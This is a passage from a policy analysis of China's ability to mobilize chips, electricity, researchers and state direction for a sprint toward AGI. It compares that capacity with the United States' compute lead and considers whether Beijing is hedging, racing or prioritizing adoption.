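| AI compute in each country, supplied since 2022 | about 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | about 16 times | Institute for Progress, via Heffernan |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | about 26 times | Epoch AI |
| National output of AI compute | about 50 times | 80,000 Hours |

A short sprint depends mostly on installed chips, so the first two rows matter most. The longer it lasts, the more it depends on chip output, where China is much further behind. The gap in installed chips is also widening. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter's summary of Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

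### New chips and the memory they need

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will make 1.5 million of them, with a combined computing power of 880,000 H100e, and that Nvidia will make 23 million H100e. If we take the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's output is 6 percent of Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites lower estimates from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei's output at roughly 1 to 2 percent of America's.

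The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000, half the total, use slower memory, so they are poorly suited to work that moves a lot of data in and out of memory. Huawei designed them mainly for the stage in which a finished model reads a user's request.

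Epoch expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of around 1 million H100s a year by 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

A government could not speed this up much by spending more. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis already expects a twentyfold increase, to 100,000 a month, in 2028. Each wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip. The government could give Huawei all of CXMT's HBM instead of the 75 percent that Epoch assumes for 2026, but other Chinese chip designers would lose what Huawei gained.

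Epoch calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Buying chips would be much faster than making them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. The US government approved H200 sales in January 2026, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government preparing for an early sprint would have had good reason to buy the chips while it could. Chinese firms did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000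 Hours.

Smuggling adds meaningfully to China's chip supply but is hard to expand on demand. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

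Chinese firms have also obtained chip parts in ways they could not count on repeating during a sprint. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei used the dies in its best AI chips.

Renting is the largest foreign source of computing power for Chinese companies. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs Nvidia chips in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, and planned to fly home with a trained model. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

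Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves rented foreign chips out of China's total of 1.9 million H100e, so that figure understates the computing power Chinese companies can use before a sprint. It might not understate what they could use during one, because the leader could press foreign data centers to cut off their Chinese customers.

### Pooling chips for one project

To concentrate the country's chips on a single effort, a government would have to find out who has them, take them off other work and get them to run together. It may also lack the legal power to requisition private chips.

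Idle chips would be the easiest to redirect, but there may not be many. An unused data center may contain no AI chips, or only old ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the surrounding district to Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. At that rate, about a quarter of the site's racks would be empty, and China would still have to find chips to fill them.

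Some installed chips do very little. According to a passage posted by the forum user kilotaras, researchers found that 17.7 percent of the chips in Alibaba Cloud's marketplace served only 1.35 percent of requests. If the other chips could take on those requests at their usual rate, about a sixth of the marketplace's chips would be freed. This second-hand figure is a poor basis for a national estimate, because it covers one company's marketplace and requests differ in how much computing they need.

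RAND also found in 2025 that China's industrial policy had allocated AI chips inefficiently. But by October 2026, demand from AI agents was raising the rental price of chips in China, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting. Owners would be unlikely to leave many good chips idle in such a market.

Most of the pool would therefore have to come from chips already doing useful work. Redirecting chips that run experiments at rival labs would set back those labs' research, while redirecting chips that serve users would slow chatbots, reduce revenue and disrupt companies that rely on AI. This disruption grows as AI use spreads, which is awkward for a country whose strategy emphasizes adoption.

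China has been building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity in public and private data centers, which might help with the search. A related project, "East Data, West Compute", had a national target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) for 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025). In 2023 China had 633 large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers.

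Such totals are of little use for estimating a sprint, because chips do far more calculations per second with less precise numbers. The national target is based on 32-bit calculations, whereas H100-equivalents (H100e) are based on 8-bit ones. Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*, reports that the city of Beijing had 82,000 petaflops of AI computing power in mid-2026. That would be about 41,000 H100e if the city counts 8-bit calculations and about 83,000 if it counts 16-bit ones.

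The network also has practical problems. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) lists mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and inefficient institutions. Sending small jobs to whichever data center has room is useful for ordinary customers, but training one large model is much harder to split across data centers.

### Unlike chips in distant places

In a typical training run, each group of chips processes part of the data and then shares its results with the other groups before the next step, so every group has to wait for the slowest.

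Suppose a project has 1,000 fast chips and adds 1,000 that are half as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones spend half their time waiting, and the pool does no more than the 1,000 fast chips did alone. If engineers give the fast chips twice as much work, the pool can do as much as 1,500 fast chips, provided the software runs well on both kinds.

Software is a serious obstacle for China. Nvidia's chips use a mature system called CUDA, while Huawei's use a less developed one called CANN. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but failed to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. As of June 2025, RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware.

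This may be improving. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China asks in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* whether that is technically plausible. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but accepts that they could use domestic ones at a higher cost.

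Distance creates another delay. A one-trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it between two cities at one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes 20 seconds of computing and the chips sit idle during the transfer, they are in use only 56 percent of the time. If the sites exchange data once every 50 steps instead, the chips are in use more than 98 percent of the time. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so training may take more steps or produce a worse model.

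Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, relays the claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The example shows that keeping chips busy 98 percent of the time is feasible. The claim would be much more informative if it included how often the sites exchanged data and how good the resulting models were.

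In a sprint, Huawei chips could take over serving customers, running small experiments and generating practice problems, which separate sites can do independently. That would free the Nvidia chips doing those jobs for the main training run. This avoids most of the trouble with using different kinds of chips together, but the Nvidia chips would still have to be close together or be moved together.

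### The gap that remains after pooling

If the figure of 16 is right, America has 16 units of computing power for China's 1. If one American developer uses a fifth of the American total (3.2 units) and China pools 60 percent of its own (0.6 units), the developer still has about 5.3 times as much as the pool. If mismatched chips and slow connections waste a third of the Chinese pool, the ratio rises to 8.

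Both shares are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. At the end of 2025 xAI, a leading American lab, had about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 4 percent of the American total if the United States had 72 percent of the world's. China's pool would be only slightly smaller than that of a developer with 5 percent, or 0.8 units. The one-fifth share better describes a leader that has also begun to concentrate its chips.

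AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* finds that the United States would keep its lead in compute even if China centralized almost all of its chips by 2027 and the United States barely centralized its own. Pooling chips could therefore bring China near the compute of a single American developer, but it would not close the gap between the countries.

A follower may also need less computing power than the leader did, because training becomes more efficient over time and the follower can skip some of the leader's experiments. The table shows how long the Chinese pool would need if the American developer's work took three months, using the 60 percent and one-fifth shares.

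| Computing needed, compared with the leader | If the US has 16 times as much | If the US has 7.2 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 16 months | 7.2 months |
| Half | 8 months | 3.6 months |
| A quarter | 4 months | 1.8 months |

The earlier timing example allowed four months for training. At a ratio of 16, the follower could finish in that time only if it needed at most a quarter of the computing power the leader used. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, the requirement would take about 15 months to fall that far. A follower that starts much sooner would need better methods or copying to make up the rest of the saving.

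These are the times a follower would need to match what the leader has already done. Meanwhile, the leader would be training its next model with several times as many chips.

### What could arrive in weeks, months or years

The ranges for data centers and chip plants come from the calibration in Sytsma's model. The "weeks" estimates are rough judgments that assume owners cooperate.

| Resource | Time before a sprint could use it | What could hold it up |
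|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China | Weeks for separate jobs, longer for one large training run | Existing users, software and location |
| Rented foreign chips | Weeks | Foreign governments |
| A finished building without servers | About 3 months | Supply of chips |
| Chips made from new memory wafers | About 5 months | Capacity of memory plants |
| A new data center | 1.25 to 5.5 years | Construction, permits and equipment |
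| A new chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years | Construction and export controls |

China builds data centers at the fast end of Sytsma's range. Világgazdaság reports that new sites around Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, take 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 months in the United States. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch estimates that buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to operation near full capacity.

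A government could save most of that time by finishing buildings in advance. Epoch's opening forecasts for Horinger buildings allow three months after structural completion to install the servers. The earlier timing example assumed that prepared sites cut construction from 12 months to six. Finished shells could save more time than that if chips were available to fill them.

Scale remains a problem for China. Its Horinger data center has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, and it would take about 14 sites of Horinger's size to match Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

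Chip plants take too long to build to help in almost any sprint. Even at the fast end of the range of construction times, a plant started on the day of the alarm would open after the 24-month response window in that example. It would also need manufacturing equipment that export controls keep out of China. Epoch does not expect China to make its own versions of the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, until after 2030.

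### Electricity

China's spare power is an advantage. In 2025 it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts since 2020 and the United States roughly 200.

Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), says China's electricity reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent. Wind and solar plants rarely produce their full rated output, so these figures overstate how much power is available at a given hour. But AI chips need little of that power. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts, a third of 1 percent of the capacity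 China added in 2025.

Ulanqab alone has commitments for about 15 gigawatts of computing capacity. If all of it powered chips as efficient as Horinger's, Ulanqab could run the equivalent of about 7 million H100s, more than three times what China had at the end of 2025.

Cheap electricity also makes little difference to the cost of a sprint. At Ulanqab's price of 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running one H100e for a year at Horinger's efficiency costs about 6,600 yuan, or a little over $900. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e to build and equip, so a year's electricity adds about 1 percent.

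Plentiful power lets China use inefficient chips. Huawei can link thousands of weaker chips into one system and pay for the extra electricity, which an American company waiting for a grid connection might be unable to do. However, this approach still requires enough chips. The United States has 2.3 times as much working data center capacity as China (56 gigawatts to 24), but about seven or more times as much AI compute. The comparison is loose because many data centers run ordinary computing, but it suggests that China has a greater shortage of AI chips than of data centers to house them.

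Electricity would matter more in a long contest. Fortune (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's view that America's weak grid could hold back AI growth. If Washington relaxed its export controls or China learned to make enough memory, China could power new chips sooner than the United States. Spare grid capacity is therefore a useful part of a hedge, though its value depends on chips that China does not yet have.

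### Whether chips can wait in storage

If chips are the limiting factor, a follower might stockpile them early for the sprint. Chinese firms have already stockpiled one component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They built up more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, enough for roughly one to two million Huawei chips.

That stockpile kept production going for about two years, but most of Huawei's remaining Samsung memory does not suit its newer 950DT chip. Epoch expects Huawei to use it in the older 910C instead. The firms also used the memory for ordinary production as they needed it. A reserve for a sprint would have had to stay unused while companies complained of shortages.

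Finished chips are worse to store because they become outdated. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. If it does, an Ascend 950 bought now and stored until late 2028 would have a quarter of the performance of a new chip.

A reserve also shrinks relative to everyone else's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a reserve equal to 10 percent of a year's worldwide sales would equal 4 percent a year later and 1.6 percent after two years. The stored chips would still do as many calculations, and more efficient training methods would let those calculations achieve more. They would be enough to reproduce an old model, but a sprint has to reach the current frontier.

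Leaving the chips idle is also costly. At Horinger's prices, a data center with 100,000 H100e costs about $7.9 billion. Sytsma notes that AI hardware may lose value quickly and tests depreciation rates of up to 25 percent a year. At that rate, the idle reserve would lose about $2 billion of its value in the first year. Ordinary equipment loses 12 to 20 percent a year and buildings only 2 to 4 percent, so shells and power lines hold their value much better than chips.

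Renting out the chips and reserving the right to take them back would be cheaper than leaving them idle. Suppose customers would pay $2 billion a year to rent those 100,000 H100e, about enough to cover the loss in value, and would accept a sudden interruption in return for a 20 percent discount. The reserve would then cost $400 million a year instead of $2 billion. The government would have to choose customers who could do without the chips, since a bank or hospital that depended on them would be hard to cut off when the sprint began.

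## People and state command: how fast a country could mobilize

A government cannot keep researchers in reserve the way it can keep chips, which it can rent out and take back in an emergency. Researchers who stop training large models soon lose touch with how the newest ones work, and the best of them take other jobs. A sprint would also require someone with the authority to move staff and equipment out of competing companies. China's government has more of that authority than most, but has used it mainly for goals that engineers could define in advance.

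### Why researchers are hard to keep in reserve

Engineers learn much of the skill of training large models by doing it. They learn which small experiments will still work at full size and how to rescue a run that is going wrong, and they write down little of it. Chipmaking offers recent evidence that such skill is hard to replace. China has been trying to copy the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines. Its engineers have parts from older ASML machines, but people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff, according to Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). About 100 recent graduates on the project are also learning by taking components apart and putting them back together while a camera at each desk records the work.

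AI skills probably go out of date faster than lithography skills. A researcher who left frontier work in the summer of 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models a few months later. If a government keeps a reserve team of 1,000 and a fifth leave each year, about 510 of the original members will remain after three years, and none of them will have trained a current model. Any replacements the government hired would learn from people whose experience is out of date.

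Researchers also have good reasons to leave projects that lag behind the frontier. They need computing power to test their ideas, and a government that is deliberately holding back would ration it. Rivals can pay them more. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He also thinks China has done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home in recent years, though he gives no figures.

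A state can keep AI researchers in reserve most cheaply when companies employ them for their own purposes, and China has several such companies. Much of its best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT's release, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Many of these people are in Hangzhou and Beijing. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* traces the city's model developers largely to Zhejiang University. Beijing has Tsinghua and Peking Universities as well as Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu. A government could gather many of the people it needed from these two cities, but it would have to take them away from their companies' work.

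Since early 2026, Beijing has required leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad. Officials choose whom to restrict by each person's importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. In September they extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, as The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports.

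The restrictions would help a hedged follower by keeping experienced people in the country and making officials identify the most important ones before an emergency. But a government worried only about leaks would impose the same restrictions, so they are weak evidence that a country is preparing to sprint. They could also shrink the pool of experienced people over time, because ambitious engineers may go abroad early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

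### The new national system

China's Communist Party calls its method of concentrating resources on a technology the "new national system" (新型举国体制). The older version dates from the 1950s, when China began a crash program to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes how the Party ran that program directly through a special commission from 1962. China was poor, so it funded only a few projects. Its scientists had to invent much of the technology because they could not get it from abroad, but factories then produced few of the weapons.

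The new version of China's mobilization system adds companies and investors. Xi Jinping and the Party's Central Committee choose the goals. The Central Science and Technology Commission, set up by the Party in 2023 and headed by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, coordinates the work, and ministries turn the goals into programs. National laboratories, leading universities, state-owned enterprises and technology companies such as Huawei carry them out. *Reorganization of China’s Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) found that officials had been preparing the 2023 reorganization for several years. A country without such a commission might have to create one in the middle of a sprint, while China already has one in reserve that costs very little to maintain.

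Money is the easiest resource for the state to move. Provinces that want a share of Beijing's national fund for AI start-ups usually have to contribute their own money, so a central decision quickly draws in local budgets. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced plans to provide 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) to the AI industry. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting.

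The state allocates chips less directly. Many cities give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Beijing's city government pays 40 percent if the chips are Chinese and 30 percent if they are foreign. Vouchers influence which chips a company rents and where, but the company still decides what to train. In a sprint, the government would need to make that decision itself.

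The state has relied on pay and on Huawei to move people. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Huawei has sent its own employees to offices, factories and research centers across the country. Those on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week.

The government's newest instrument is National Data Group, a central state-owned company launched in October 2026 that will pool data across industries and regions, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The company could eventually supply data to a national AI project, but according to *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026), it has not yet disclosed specific projects or how companies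 will get access.

### Legal power and practiced ability

It is hard to tell from public documents what officials are entitled to demand of a private company under the new national system. Asia Times reported that Beijing did not publish the full text of its plan for using the system to develop high technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes private firms as "social resources" that the Party aligns with its goals through political incentives and the design of institutions. This describes influence over firms but leaves open whether officials could lawfully seize a company's chips or reassign its staff.

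China's legal power over individuals is clearer. Rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Beijing has often blocked actions by private AI companies. It ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. It also told companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Such orders only require a company to refrain from something, whereas a sprint would require rival companies to hand over their best people, code and chips and then cooperate well enough to build something none of them had built before.

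The state has more practice organizing cooperation among companies it owns. Cheung counts about two dozen central "innovation consortia", in which a state-owned enterprise leads a group of universities, research institutes and private firms. The fields he names include computing networks and industrial software but not frontier AI models, where private companies are ahead. A state-owned enterprise put in charge of DeepSeek and Alibaba would know less about the work than either of them.

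Beijing credits the new national system with its lunar missions, its Beidou navigation satellites and its C919 passenger jet. State organizations led this work, and engineers could specify each achievement in advance, but nobody can write a comparable specification for AGI. Cheung also points out that leaders under Mao could easily justify mobilization because the country was on a war footing. A government that had only ambiguous evidence about AGI would find it harder to persuade companies and provinces to give up their own plans.

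### What the chip-equipment effort achieved

The most informative recent test of how fast a country could mobilize is China's attempt to copy ASML's best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. American pressure has kept ASML from selling any to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, and that people familiar with the effort called it China's Manhattan Project.

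The prototype came after a six-year government drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers involved. The team finished the machine in early 2025. It can generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip by December. The government's target for a working chip is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The whole effort would then take nine to 11 years, counting from 2019.

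That would still be much faster than ASML, which built its first prototype in 2001 but did not see commercial chips made with the technology until 2019. But the Chinese team already knows that the machine can work, which ASML had to find out. A sprint toward AGI would lose much of this advantage if the leader kept its methods secret. To reproduce the conditions of the Shenzhen project, China would have to recruit engineers who had trained the leader's newest models.

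Money and priority have not removed every bottleneck. The Shenzhen team has struggled to get optical systems as precise as those of the German supplier Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make. In October 2026 the Chinese company Landau Flint, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, displayed an EUV light source that its staff said was three to five years from series production. That would mean 2029 to 2031, close to the more realistic date Reuters heard. One of the company's systems produces just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). A Huawei executive confirmed the same month that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, as *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports.

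A companion effort shows that Beijing can combine rival teams. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, took in engineers from two Chinese lithography firms to build deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology. Production had started by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Most of those three years probably went into engineering, so the case is weak evidence of how long the merger itself took.

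An AI sprint could move faster than either effort, because training a model takes months and does not require a new kind of mirror. But these projects suggest that a government cannot quickly obtain expertise it lacks by issuing orders. Former ASML staff in Shenzhen work under false names, and Huawei's teams do not know what the others are doing. Such secrecy would hurt AI research, because Chinese AI labs benefit from building on one another's published work.

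China's local subsidies for AI computing show how mobilization can waste resources. Provincial officials win promotion through visible achievements in industries Beijing favors, so many back the same industries. Standard computing vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered vouchers worth up to $1.1 million. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The inefficient allocation of AI chips that RAND found fits this pattern. The EUV project had one goal and an easy test of success, which was whether the machine could make chips, while a province can open a data center and report success even if the chips inside do little useful work.

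### One national project or several rivals

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how China might fully centralize its AI development. In the story, China's leader commits to an all-out AI effort in mid-2026 and begins to nationalize research. Companies first share information, and over the following year their best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company. The government builds a secure development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and more than 80 percent of new chips go there. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in the story, and the group controls almost half of that, or about 6 percent of the world total.

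These shares are assumptions in a piece of fiction, so they are not evidence that China could carry out such a merger. The imagined starting date has also passed. In summer 2026, American Affairs described the central government as still supporting several approaches to AI at once, and said nobody had yet seen what a Chinese policy built around a single approach would look like.

The case for centralizing is strongest when each lab has too few chips to succeed alone. Suppose four labs each have an independent 5 percent chance of reaching the frontier. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 percent. If a merged lab with all their chips would have a 40 percent chance, merging more than doubles the chance of success.

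If the main difficulty is finding the right method, separate labs may do better. If each of the four has an independent 25 percent chance, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 40 percent for the merged lab. The true figure would be lower than 68 percent because real labs read the same papers and copy the same American models. But separate labs would still have the advantage that more than one set of managers decides which ideas to drop.

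RAND attributes most of China's recent growth in AI to innovation at private companies, with help from the state, which is a reason for caution about merging those companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state has so far mostly built computing centers, funded research and set standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have been responsible for turning breakthroughs into products. A merger would take decisions away from the people whose judgment kept China close to the frontier. But a follower that has run out of things to copy and has a sixteenth of the leader's training compute may not be able to sustain four separate attempts.

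Merging labs also takes time. If negotiations over staff, code and leadership added four months to the prepared follower's response in the earlier timing example, its chance of finishing in time would fall from 54 to 45 percent, and the value of hedging would drop from 9.4 to 6.1. The merger would not delay the response if the government could complete it during the six months it took to finish the data centers. The government could prepare by agreeing in advance who would lead the project and which teams would join.

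A government could also pool the chips and keep two or three teams competing to use them. The EUV effort may already work somewhat like this. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports that two groups of scientists are developing light sources in parallel. The government would then have to decide when to stop funding the weaker teams. If it waited too long, it would lose much of the benefit of pooling.

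### Other technical routes in Wuhan

A plan to mobilize quickly assumes that the follower knows what to build. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines state institutes that doubt large language models alone will lead to AGI. These institutes are working on "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with real surroundings or a close simulation of them.

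Two groups share a development zone in Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a platform there in 2021 that supplies AI to local industry and is meant to improve with use. The institute also leads a laboratory with a planned staff of 200. In 2022 Peking University set up a second institute, whose chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. His group is building a "large-scale social simulator", which combines data on individuals, groups and public services to model how a city behaves. Its developers want it to help govern cities, and they expect that AI learning from so much human activity will develop toward general intelligence.

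Hannas and colleagues see this as a possible route to AGI that American observers have overlooked. Their evidence that it is promising comes largely from the developers' own descriptions and from official plans, which show what the institutes are trying to do but not that the method works. A tool for monitoring and managing a large city would also attract state money whether or not it led to AGI.

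The Wuhan work protects China against the risk that language models cannot reach AGI. In that case, the leader may spend heavily on a method that stalls, and a country that has kept other lines of research alive might get there first. If language models can reach AGI, the danger is arriving late, and the simulator does little to speed up a sprint. If there were a 30 percent chance that language models fall short, and a 10 percent chance that the Wuhan approach succeeds in that case, the work would add 3 percentage points to China's overall chance of reaching AGI. That could still justify the cost of a few hundred researchers.

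The two kinds of hedge overlap a little. The Institute of Automation's group also builds a large model, Zidong Taichu, with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so its staff have some of the skills a sprint would need. But they have been practicing on a small scale. The computing center that hosts the model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, equivalent to 200 to 400 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations.

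## Whether China is hedging or racing with too few chips

China has frontier labs, spare electricity and a Party commission that could direct a sprint toward AGI. It might be keeping them ready on purpose, or have them only because it is a large economy with a strong technology industry. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is prioritizing the wide use of AI, treating AGI as a central state goal, deliberately hedging, or racing with too few chips.

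### Four readings

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing. They think its leaders want AI mainly to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step toward it that probably won't be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes China's focus on adopting AI partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. To the extent that the shortage explains this focus, it isn't evidence that China has chosen not to race.

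Although Chinese leaders put adoption first, AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about", according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson (2026) interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI*. He thinks Americans fit every new development into a story that ends in AGI, while Chinese leaders judge the evidence without that ending in mind.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that China's government is interested in AGI as well as applications. It traces this interest to 2017, when the State Council listed mathematical models of general AI among its research goals. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI under Zhu Songchun, the scientist behind the Wuhan simulator. In 2023, the city's measures included pooling computing power from several clouds and "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Inner Mongolia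 and Anhui held AGI competitions.

This record shows that officials want AGI and fund research on it, but not that they are in a hurry. In a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between a believer and a skeptic, the skeptic pointed to an industry ministry funding round that named AGI as a focus. The ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse, and the round's projects aimed at data centers with 1,024 chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

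ChinaTalk's believer answered such comparisons by arguing that China would build large clusters if it had the chips. Some Chinese scholars also say that Washington imposed the limit. An analysis from Fudan University argues that the Biden administration's export controls targeted China's entire process for developing frontier AI. Chow likewise describes Chinese developers as racing to close the gap in self-improving AI. If this reading is right, China is following because it lacks the chips to lead.

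The view that China is deliberately hedging has the fewest advocates. Qian comes close to it in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will soon transform everything, and she writes of a future point when Beijing decides to race instead of explore. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers", by which he meant that they expect to borrow American solutions to safety and security problems. He did not mention a reserve or a trigger, and he thinks the labs are more serious about AGI than most observers believe.

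### Why spending and lag cannot settle it

A chip shortage hides how many chips a country wants. Suppose a racing country would buy 100 units of computing power, a hedger 40, and a country interested only in adoption 35. If only 30 units are for sale to each, all three buy 30, spend the same amount, and probably lag equally far behind the frontier.

If the supply rises to 80, the racer buys 80, the hedger 40 and the adopter 35. An observer can then identify the racer but would still struggle to tell the hedger from the adopter, because those two differ mainly in what they do with the last few units. The observer therefore needs a change in supply to tell a hedger from a racer, and evidence about reserves to tell a hedger from an adopter.

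The lag could also have a cause other than policy or chips. In remarks translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said that Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once somebody has proved it works, but that few people will work on problems that may have no solution. He blamed the economic environment, the business environment and culture, and listed chipmaking machines and software as separate obstacles. If he is right, China could get all the chips it wanted, try to race, and still look like a follower for some time.

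### Observations that would separate the readings

| Observation | Adoption first | Deliberate hedge | Racing, short of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips come on sale | Companies buy what customers need | The state also buys or reserves some for a sprint | Companies and the state buy all they can |
| Chips are scarce | Most serve users | Most serve users, but the state can recall them | Most train new models |
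| Capacity stands idle | By mistake | On purpose | Rarely |
| The leader makes a breakthrough | Companies look for uses | Officials check it against a trigger | The effort is already at its limit |

The table has no column for the Jamestown Foundation's reading because that reading is about China's goal rather than its pace. A government that wanted AGI by 2040 could behave today in any of the ways the columns describe.

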